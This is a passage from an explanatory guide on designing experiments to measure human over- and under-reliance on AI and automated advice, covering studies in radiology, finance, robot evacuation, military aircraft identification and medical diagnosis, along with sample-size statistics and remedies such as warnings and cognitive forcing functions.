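Reviews of the field do not establish whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis covered, 13 reported a measure of over-reliance and 8 a measure of under-reliance. They conclude that researchers have somewhat overlooked under-reliance. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Peh and colleagues, found that people working with AI do better on average than people working alone, but often worse than whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI. Either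 following bad advice or rejecting good advice could produce that shortfall.

Much of the apparent conflict with the over-reliance studies comes from what researchers choose to measure. An experimenter who plants mistakes in an aid's advice and counts how many of them people accept can find over-reliance but not under-reliance. An experimenter who measures how far people move towards an accurate aid's advice will mostly find under-reliance, because most of the advice is right and the usual error is failing to use it. The same people can show both problems. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight across all cases, but still made errors by following it when it was uncertain.

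People's prior knowledge also affects how much they rely on advice. The radiologists and physicians had years of training, while Marcoccia's participants had to answer questions about film details that few people remember. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, so that literature may overstate how readily professionals defer to advice. But expertise is only part of the explanation. Lyell's final-year medical students missed many more harmful medicines when the alerts were faulty, and some of the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* changed correct judgements to follow wrong advice.

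Many of the under-reliant professionals had already committed themselves to an answer, but that does not seem enough to explain the differences either. Agarwal and colleagues also found no average benefit from the AI when they compared only the first set of cases that each radiologist saw, before anyone had judged the same patient without it. Payment does not explain the differences, since a bonus for accuracy made Marcoccia's participants more careful but had no significant effect on the radiologists.

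### Why stated trust is a poor substitute for behaviour

Asking people whether they trust an aid is not enough to measure how much they rely on it, though it would be much cheaper than running a trial. Experiments by Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, show why. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), a Russian news report, describes three experiments with more than 1,250 people in all (Antipov, 2026). Participants first said whether they would prefer financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose a human. They then studied an investment, made a provisional decision, and received advice from a human or an AI, assigned at random. After that, they could change the amount they had invested. Their choices could win or lose them real money.

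In all three experiments, people adjusted their investments about as much after advice from an AI as after advice from a human. In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, which appears to cover two of the three experiments, reports the same similarity among 716 people. Musso and Kappes (2023) describe one experiment with 138 participants and 32 rounds of investment, and another with 578 participants and 26 rounds, so the result rests on repeated decisions by each person.

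Random assignment matters to the interpretation because people who dislike AI might never have seen its advice if they had been free to choose. The experiments suggest that this dislike affects whom people consult more than how they use the advice they get. A survey of attitudes might therefore help predict how many employees will open an optional chatbot, but it would be less useful for the city's reviewers, who would see a recommendation on every claim.

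These experiments measured influence, not over-reliance, because the researchers did not test whether the AI's advice was accurate or profitable. A person who distrusts AI in general but accepts a sound recommendation has behaved sensibly. According to Antipov, the researchers suggest that people may dislike the technology for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of a particular piece of advice. If so, asking people about the specific aid might predict their behaviour better than asking them about AI in general. The finding on trust comes from only one experiment, and a failure to detect a link does not prove that none exists.

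Warnings that ought to reduce trust in a system may not reduce its influence. Greubel and colleagues told some participants that a bank provided the chatbot and had an interest in the choice, but the chatbot influenced them as much as it influenced the other participants.

Favourable opinions can be equally misleading. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's predictions about a quarter of the weight they deserved. Yet in a survey at the end, only 16 per cent thought that the AI was inaccurate, and only 13 per cent thought it unlikely to help in clinical practice. A manager who read those answers would expect the radiologists to use the predictions fully, or even to rely on them too much.

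People's ratings of their own skill have a similar weakness. Peh and colleagues cite a review that found 16 scales for measuring AI literacy, of which only three tested performance and the rest relied on self-ratings. Even a test of knowledge may not help much, because a person can know that chatbots invent facts and still miss an invented fact in a report they are rushing to finish.

Questionnaires can still help explain behaviour once the experimenter has measured it. After the trial, the city could ask each aided reviewer how many of the 40 recommendations they thought were wrong. A reviewer who accepted six of the eight mistakes and answers "one or two" probably over-trusted the aid and may need to see its record. A reviewer who also accepted six but answers "about eight" knew how often the aid failed, so the city should find out whether that reviewer had the time and documents to check.

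## Choosing participants, setting and sample size

A purchaser wants to know how its own staff will use an aid at work, but most experimenters test other people in other settings. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent experiments, argues that researchers have largely neglected realistic decisions. One reason is that realistic experiments are usually more expensive or harder to control.

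| | Laboratory | Online | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | High for some staged events, but participants know they are in an experiment | Low for physical tasks, better for work people do on a screen anyway | Highest |
| Control | High | Moderate, because nobody sees what else participants are doing | Low, because of interruptions and talk between colleagues |
| Cost per person | High | Low | High, mostly in staff time |
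| Usual numbers | Tens | Hundreds or thousands | Limited by the size of the workforce |
| Access to professionals | Difficult, so many participants are students | Possible through employers and colleges | Direct, if the employer agrees |

The city in the invented example could test its reviewers online and lose little realism, because they already decide claims on a screen. The choice is harder for researchers studying what people do in a fire, because an online test would be less realistic.

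### A staged fire in the laboratory

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them college students. Each followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled twice, and for others it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. Once the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building rather than to the marked doorway they had come in through.

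All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, according to *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers then tested other robot failures on small groups. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in. Paul Robinette, who led the work, gave the totals for all 42 participants in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016): 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 people in the smaller experiments followed the robot.

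All 26 participants followed the robot, but with so few people that result is still compatible with as many as 13 per cent of people refusing to follow. Ubergizmo (2016), a gadget blog, reports that two more people stayed in the room and were not counted among the 26. Because all 26 followed, the experiment could not measure how much the robot's earlier mistakes mattered.

The 26 also may not have made a mistake. The robot pointed to a real exit, and no group faced the smoke without a robot, so nobody knows how many people would have chosen the marked doorway without one. The dark room result is better evidence of over-reliance, but it comes from far fewer people.

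The researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of an emergency. *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, lists their less alarming explanations: participants may have known that they were in no real danger, trusted technology because they were young, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The first explanation is hard to rule out. A volunteer can reasonably believe that a university would not endanger its visitors, and someone who thinks the fire is fake loses nothing by following the robot. The researchers had also told participants that they were testing how well the robot guided people to a room, which gave participants a good reason to follow it.

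An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by having a sign or a member of staff, instead of the robot, point some participants to the same exit. If people followed the sign just as readily, the robot would have no special authority. Asking participants afterwards whether they believed the fire was real would help too, although some may not admit that they were fooled.

Nayyar, Paik and colleagues later repeated the main result with more people in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023). They set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 unsuspecting participants, and 95.28 per cent followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. The larger sample makes chance an unlikely explanation, but these people also knew they were taking part in research. Most real evacuees have other people around them, and *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided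 Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that when groups of people in a simulation ran towards a different exit, most participants followed the crowd instead of the robot.

The Georgia Tech team got a different result online. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of two virtual mazes and let them choose before each one whether to use a guide robot. In one experiment, participants earned a bonus of up to $1 for a quick exit. In the other, they had to imagine an emergency and "survived" if they got out within 60 seconds.

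| What was at stake | Used the robot again after it did well | Used it again after it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Imagined survival | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |

When only a bonus was at stake, the robot's failure had an effect small enough to be due to chance. When people imagined that their lives were at stake, nearly half abandoned the robot, whereas nobody in the main smoke experiment did. The two maze experiments used different robots and instructions, so the stakes may not be the only cause of their different results. People in the mazes also chose calmly, before the clock started. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) concludes that evacuation simulations need support from real-world experiments. These are difficult to stage, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022)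 proposes virtual reality as a compromise.

### Nine thousand people online

Online experiments can recruit enough people to detect small effects and compare many kinds of participant. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,016 adults in nine countries across North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. Participants learned which features distinguished their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft.

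After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could then change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The 16 per cent figure rests on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. People with different AI backgrounds also differ in many other ways, so these results do not show that a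 course on AI would change anyone's behaviour.

The large sample revealed some very small effects. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by 1.7 percentage points, a difference too small to detect in a laboratory study with 26 participants.

But changed answers measure influence rather than over-reliance, because they include changes from wrong to right. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right, when guessing would have given 2.5. A person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted participants' first answers about half the time. They changed 23 per cent of their answers overall, so they accepted the advice in a little under half of the disagreements. Since they could barely do the task, they may have accepted it too rarely.

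A hypothetical security task can show whether a label or description makes people more willing to accept advice, but not how often a soldier would accept a wrong identification when a mistake could kill someone. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a suitable sample because relatively junior personnel do this kind of work and there was no reason to expect those personnel to behave differently from the public.

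In their next experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were also young and had attended university. They estimate that on the easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed the AI's wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The paper also gives rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which are lower because they include trials on which the advice was right.

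Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the public's 52 per cent. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but people who can tell the aircraft apart may still treat advice differently from people who cannot.

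A purchaser can learn from this study that results from the public may not apply to trained staff, and that trained people need not be expensive to recruit. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 of the cadets and offered bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. About 45 per cent completed the survey, in a median of 12 minutes. Those who volunteered may have been more conscientious than the rest.

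### What can spoil an online sample

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, took more precautions than many online experimenters. They asked 295 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from either humans or an AI, and half of the predictions were wrong. Each face appeared with a right prediction for some participants and a wrong one for others, so the difficulty of the faces cannot explain the results.

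The label made no significant difference. Participants' answers matched right predictions 76 per cent of the time and wrong ones 43 per cent. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the predictions strategically, following them more when they were right, but people who ignored the predictions would also agree more often with the right ones. In an earlier study without predictions, people judged such faces correctly 67 per cent of the time, so they would have matched 67 per cent of right predictions and 33 per cent of wrong ones. Seeing the predictions therefore raised agreement by about 9 percentage points when they were right and 10 when they were wrong, which suggests that participants could not tell right predictions from wrong ones.

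Even this depends on a baseline from an earlier study. The paper also reports that people in that study averaged about 71 per cent on the faces chosen for the new one. Against that baseline, correct guidance raised scores by 5 points and incorrect guidance lowered them by 14. A no-aid group recruited at the same time would have provided a direct baseline.

Among people given AI guidance, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. The researchers found no such link among people given human guidance. However, they measured these attitudes after the task and could not assign them at random.

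Participants who click without reading can look over-reliant or independent, depending on where they click. Pearson and colleagues included four faces with obvious defects, such as missing features, and excluded nine people who failed to identify at least three of them. They put these checks in the first two thirds of the session, so people who lost interest near the end would have passed. An experimenter should spread checks over the whole session and apply the same exclusion rule to every group. Seeded errors make poor attention checks, because excluding people who accept them removes the behaviour the trial is supposed to measure.

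**Weak stakes.** Pearson and colleagues paid everyone £5 however well they did, so participants lost nothing by following bad guidance. Paying for accuracy helps, as it did in Marcoccia's experiments with film questions, but money is not everyone's main motive. In the maze experiment with a bonus, only about half of the participants ranked money as their most important motivation, and nearly a quarter ranked fun first. The experimenter can also base payments on how serious each mistake would be in practice, for example by deducting more for wrongly refusing a claim than for wrongly paying one. Even then, a small deduction motivates people much less than knowing that a family may lose its home.

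**Secret use of AI.** If participants in the no-aid group secretly ask a chatbot for answers, their scores no longer measure unaided performance. Attention checks do not solve this, because a person can read every question carefully and still copy the answers. In Marcoccia's experiments, unpaid participants without AI averaged 27.5 per cent on the film questions, while the best of the newer models got five of the six right. If one participant in ten had secretly copied from a model that good, the others would have averaged only about 21 per cent. Secret use can't have been the norm, or the group would have scored much higher.

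In the invented city trial, suppose that six of the 30 no-aid reviewers paste every claim into a chatbot and copy its answer. If the chatbot is right on all eight claims where the aid is wrong, the group's error rate on those claims falls from 20 to 16 per cent, and the apparent harm from the aid rises from 30 to 34 percentage points. If the chatbot makes the same eight mistakes as the aid, the group's error rate rises to 36 per cent and the apparent harm falls to 14 points. The second case is more likely if the aid and the chatbot run on the same model.

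The surest way to prevent outside help is to test participants in a supervised room, on computers that open only the trial. Online, an experimenter can record when participants leave the page or paste text, and can show documents as images to make copying harder, although participants can get around both measures with a phone camera. Short time limits like those in the aircraft task leave little time to consult anything, but they make the task unlike unhurried office work. It also helps to explain to participants why outside help would ruin the results, and to ask them at the end whether they used any, promising that the answer will not affect their pay.

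If the budget allows, the experimenter can test part of the no-aid group under supervision and compare its scores with those of the rest. A large gap could mean that unsupervised participants used chatbots, though people may also try harder when watched. The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, because removing suspected chatbot users from only the no-aid group would leave different kinds of people in the two groups.

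### Testing staff at work

A workplace trial avoids most doubts about whether participants resemble the intended users, but seeding errors in live cases could harm people. The city could instead mix closed claims with known correct answers into its reviewers' normal queue and make sure that no decision on them takes effect. Reviewers should know that the trial is happening, even if they don't know which claims belong to it.

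Colleagues can spread news of a planted error through an office in a morning. Assigning whole teams to work with or without the aid limits this, but members of a team tend to work alike, so each person adds less information. Managers should also agree not to see individual results. Otherwise the reviewers will treat the trial as an examination and check more carefully than usual.

### How many people and how many errors

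In the invented trial, each group has 30 reviewers who each see the eight claims on which the aid is wrong, giving 240 answers per group. These answers are not independent, because some reviewers are more careful than others. A careless reviewer may accept seven of the aid's mistakes and a careful one only two, so after a few answers from one person, the next adds little. The 240 answers therefore provide much less information than one answer from each of 240 reviewers would.

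Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-person correlation. It is 0 if a person's answers are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 if each person gets every case right or every case wrong. The **design effect** is the factor by which the similarity reduces the value of the sample:

design effect = 1 + (answers per person − 1) × within-person correlation

With eight answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4. Dividing 240 by 2.4 gives an effective sample of 100 per group. The aided group's error rate on these claims is 50 per cent and the no-aid group's is 20, so the margin of error for the difference is

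1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 0.125

The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 17 to 43 points. An analyst who treated all 240 answers as independent would get 22 to 38. Both intervals show that the aid does harm, but the difference between them could change a decision. If the city had resolved to reject any aid that clearly added more than 20 points to the error rate, it would reject this one based on the narrower interval, even though the correct interval includes values below 20.

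More people usually help more than more errors per person. The table keeps the correlation at 0.2.

| Reviewers per group | Seeded errors each | Answers | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 240 | 100 |
| 30 | 16 | 480 | 120 |
| 60 | 8 | 480 | 200 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

With 30 reviewers per group, the effective sample can never exceed 150, however many errors each reviewer sees. Keeping errors rare means recruiting more reviewers. The last row shows that a trial with one seeded error per reviewer needs 100 reviewers per group to match a trial with 30 who see eight errors each.

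The same caution applies to large totals in published work. Campagner et al. (2026) analysed 15,000 decisions from four medical studies, but 330 clinicians made them, about 45 each. If the correlation were 0.2 there too, the 15,000 decisions would carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones.

Before the trial, the experimenter should decide the smallest difference that matters and calculate the sample size from it. With 30 reviewers per group, the city has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 20 to about 38 per cent. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, it would need nearly 90 per group. The true correlation is unknown until people have taken part, so a pilot should estimate it. If it were 0.4, the city's effective sample would be only 63 per group.

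The simplest way to analyse such data is to calculate one error rate for each person and compare the two sets of 30 rates. Horowitz and Kahn instead used standard errors that allow for the similarity of each person's answers, which was necessary because their 90,160 observations came from 9,016 people. Kahn and colleagues' first comparison of cadets and the public wrongly treated every trial as independent, and gave a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce so large a difference. Their regression correctly allowed for clustering and gave a probability of about 0.01. The evidence for a difference is good but not overwhelming, although the two analyses also differ in other ways.

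### Variation between cases

The interval of 17 to 43 points applies to other reviewers who see the same eight claims. The city will buy the aid to use on thousands of claims, and the aid will make other mistakes on those. Dissanayake's experiment with programmers showed that some mistakes are much easier to catch than others.

Suppose the harm from the aid's mistakes varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the eight claims are a random sample of its mistakes, the interval widens to about 11 to 49 points. Even with an unlimited number of reviewers, the interval would be 16 to 44 points, because the trial would still include only eight mistakes.

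The city can narrow the interval without giving reviewers more work by preparing 40 seeded errors and giving each reviewer a different eight. With 30 reviewers per group, the interval would be about 16 to 44 points. Both groups must see the same 40 claims equally often. The analyst needs a statistical model that allows for differences between claims as well as between people. The report should give the error rate for each claim, so that readers can see whether two or three difficult ones produced the result.

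### Preregistration

An experimenter who measures many things can usually find one that supports a favourite conclusion. If an aid has no effect and the analyst tests five unrelated measures at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23 per cent. **Preregistration** guards against this. The experimenter files a dated plan with a public registry before collecting data, so readers can compare the plan with what the experimenter did.

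The plan for the city should name the main measure, which would be the error rate on claims where the aid is wrong, compared with the no-aid group's rate on the same claims. It should fix the number of reviewers and the stopping rule in advance, because checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant one makes false positives more likely. It should also state who will be excluded and how the analysis will account for suspected chatbot use and clustering.

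Researchers can run analyses that aren't in the plan if the report labels them as unplanned. Pearson and colleagues registered their methods and marked their later analyses as exploratory. The report should also account for every participant. Pearson and colleagues started with 322 people and list 26 exclusions, which leaves 296, but they analysed 295. One person cannot have changed their results, but a few unexplained exclusions could change the results of a trial with 30 reviewers per group.

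## Testing whether a remedy works

A purchaser who learns that reviewers let an aid's mistakes through will want to know how to prevent this. An experimenter can test a remedy, such as a warning or a training course, by adding a group that works with both the aid and the remedy. The experimenter must assign people to groups at random. Staff who volunteer for a course may already be more careful than their colleagues, and comparing the two would then make the course look more effective than it is.

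Suppose two more groups of reviewers in the invented city trial judge the same 40 claims. One group reads a stern warning that the software makes mistakes. The other sees each recommendation with a link to the document it is based on.

| Group | Right on the 32 claims where the aid is right | Right on the 8 where it is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Aid | 92% | 50% | 83.6% |
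| Aid and warning | 81% | 70% | 78.8% |
| Aid and link | 92% | 65% | 86.6% |

The warning makes reviewers reject 19 per cent of right recommendations instead of 8 per cent, and they end up doing worse than people with no aid. The city would miss this and choose the warning if it counted only the aid's mistakes. The warning makes reviewers more suspicious but no better at telling good recommendations from bad. Their sensitivity stays at about 1.4 with the warning, while the link raises it to about 1.8.

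The net effect of a remedy depends on how often the aid is wrong:

net gain = p × (rise in accuracy when the aid is wrong) − (1 − p) × (fall in accuracy when the aid is right)

Here p is the share of cases the aid gets wrong. For the warning, this gives 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 11, a loss of 4.8 points. Trials with seeded errors usually have a higher p than real use, so the experimenter should repeat the calculation with the product's real error rate. If some mistakes do more harm than others, the two terms also need different weights.

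Remedies tend to have smaller effects than the aid itself, so testing them takes more people. The city would need about 50 reviewers per group instead of 30 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the link's 15-point benefit. Even then, the margin of error on how often reviewers reject correct recommendations would be about 5 points, or 1.6 claims per reviewer, which is more than the 1.2 claims the link saves. A report of "no significant increase" in these rejections is therefore weak evidence that a remedy doesn't increase them, unless the confidence interval excludes an increase large enough to matter.

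The experimenter should also record how long each claim takes. If opening the link adds two minutes to every claim, 40 claims take 80 minutes longer, which is more than an hour for each mistake prevented.

### Training, prompts and a second person

Training may improve people's judgement whether or not they have an aid. An experimenter can check this by training some of the no-aid group too. Crossing conditions in this way also lets experimenters test several remedies in one experiment, as Skitka did in a second study with the flight simulator.

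All 144 students in that study had a monitor that missed six events and gave six wrong directives. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

In training, some students learned that they could check the monitor's directives against the map and gauges, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, and studied what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

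On average, students missed 1.85 of the six unflagged events, and no remedy significantly reduced that number. They followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives, and only training made a significant difference:

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, plus teaching about the two errors | 2.59 |

Skitka reports that the students who learned about the errors did significantly better than both other groups. The averages and standard deviations support a difference from the group told that they could check. But with about 32 crews in each group, the gap of 0.72 between the trained students and the group told that they must check could be due to chance. Teaching people about automation bias may therefore add little to a firm instruction to verify. Even the best group followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives.

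It is less surprising that the "Verify" prompt did not reduce omission errors. The prompt appeared only with a directive, so students never saw it when the monitor was silent.

The result for pairs does not rule out a benefit from a second person. If both students had watched independently and as well as a student working alone, pairs should have missed less than half as many events, and the experiment would very probably have detected that. But it had a good chance of detecting a reduction only if the reduction was at least about one event in six, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic. A purchaser who pays for a second reviewer should find out whether that person checks each case or assumes that the first reviewer has done so.

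Skitka's account of this study does not give results for the events that the monitor handled correctly. Students who learned about automation bias may also have ignored more of the monitor's correct directives.

### Physicians who had taken an AI course

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested whether professionals still over-rely on language models after being trained to use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

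Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for 22 physicians, and gave the other 22 recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

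The main outcome in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) was a score for diagnostic reasoning. Physicians had to give three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then choose the most likely one and propose next steps. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the answers.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3. After statistical adjustment, the loss was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), or 18.3 points for the top diagnosis alone. These figures average all six cases, though only three had flawed recommendations. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the 14.0-point average reflects a loss of about 28 points on the flawed cases.

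The trial shows that physicians were still susceptible to the errors after a 20-hour course. It cannot show whether the course helped, because all the physicians had taken it. To test the course, the researchers would have had to assign some physicians to take it only after the trial.

The loss also reflects more than over-reliance because, as with Lyell's prescribing alerts, a comparison with error-free advice mixes the harm from wrong advice with the lack of right advice. The effect of lacking right advice could be large. In the group's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians worked either with a language model or with conventional resources only. Those with the model scored 71.4 per cent and the others 42.6, in about the same time per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians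 who could consult it, so those physicians probably rejected or overlooked some good advice. A remedy that made them more suspicious of all advice could easily lower their scores.

### A warning light for each case

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried to direct physicians' suspicion to the recommendations that warranted it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training each diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians given the remedy saw a panel that showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top, to set expectations, and a coloured rating of the particular recommendation below.

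According to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a trial database, three language models each generate a confidence score for the recommendation. The signal is red if the average score is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent.

Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 points higher than those without (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is promising, but it combines cases with flawed and sound recommendations, so it doesn't show how many more errors the physicians caught or whether they rejected more good advice. Suppose, for illustration, that scores rose by 20 points on the flawed cases and fell by 4.8 on the sound ones. The average would rise by 7.6 points if half the recommendations were flawed, but with a product that was wrong in one case out of ten, the same remedy would lower the average by 2.3 points.

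The signal may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so another model, or even the same one, could detect the errors. Similar models are more likely to miss a model's own mistakes, and a green light on one of those could make a physician less careful. A trial for a purchaser should therefore include the product's own mistakes.

The trial cannot separate the effects of the accuracy figure and the coloured signal because the same physicians received both. A purchaser also needs to know whether the signals slowed physicians down, but the outcomes in another copy of the registration (Syfrah, 2026) do not include time.

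### Deciding before seeing the advice

Making reviewers answer before they see the aid's advice is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts a quick judgement to make people think. Medicine and aviation used the idea first, in checklists and in pauses to consider another diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues brought cognitive forcing functions to wide attention in AI research in 2021. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes their main finding as a trade-off. Forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Staff who find a step frustrating may get round it, for example by typing any answer just to see the aid's answer. A short trial may end before they learn to do that.

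Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

In Fogliato's experiment with veterinary radiologists, deciding before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy on the clearest findings by 4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 when the AI was right. At those rates, which are only suggestive, deciding first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings. Even a modest loss of good advice therefore matters when an aid is usually right.

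Deciding first also requires reviewers to do the whole task themselves, which loses much of the time saving that an aid is supposed to provide. A deployer could limit the extra work by having reviewers decide first only in high-stakes cases or in a random sample of cases. The random sample would also provide a continuing record of how well reviewers judge without help.

### Explanations

An explanation of how an aid reached its answer may help a reviewer spot mistakes, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the answer easier than doing the task unaided. For example, a highlighted sentence in a tenancy agreement may let a reviewer check the rent in seconds, while a list of the factors the software weighted heavily does not show whether it read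 the rent correctly.

Another of Skitka's experiments supports the same conclusion. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed a fault in the other. Before each of 18 decisions, they read how reliable each source was. On average they did not favour the computer, and they mostly chose the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people made commission errors in the simulator because they had not checked the gauges, not because they had checked and dismissed them. Choices in an imagined emergency are only indirect evidence about behaviour in a real one, but if Skitka is right, putting the relevant evidence next to the recommendation should help more than telling people to look for it.

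Explanations can have opposing effects on the same people. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people estimate price categories online with an AI's help, and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it transparent were less likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong recommendation. But those people also tended to think the AI was more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people with those beliefs abandoned correct answers more often. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the beliefs, so the evidence for this chain of causes is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the explanations themselves. They found no comparable effects on whether people adopted correct recommendations.

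The two tendencies may roughly cancel out across many experiments. According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people performed with AI. A purchaser should therefore ask for a test of the product's own explanations, and for results for cases where its answers are wrong.

### Warnings about error and reminders of responsibility

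A warning costs almost nothing, and EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of automation bias. But a warning's effect seems to depend on what it warns about.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people shortlist job applicants using an AI dashboard. Some participants received only general information about the system. Others also learned that it could make errors, or that they were responsible for the decision. Those who learned about errors checked the applicants' data more thoroughly, but those reminded of their responsibility did not. The lack of effect from the reminder was unexpected, because students in Skitka's first experiment who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility made more errors.

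Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. But the most thorough participants may have been better at the task, so an experimenter should not treat extra checking as proof of better decisions.

Vicente and Matute's recent experiments at the University of Deusto and elsewhere measured people's decisions directly to test whether warnings reduce both the errors people make with a biased AI and those they keep making after it is switched off. Participants classified 60 images of fictitious tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave advice on each image and was always wrong about one type of image, which made up ten of the 60. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

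In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80 per cent were correct. In the other two, with 198 and 243 people, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives error rates on the type of image that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was off |
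|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

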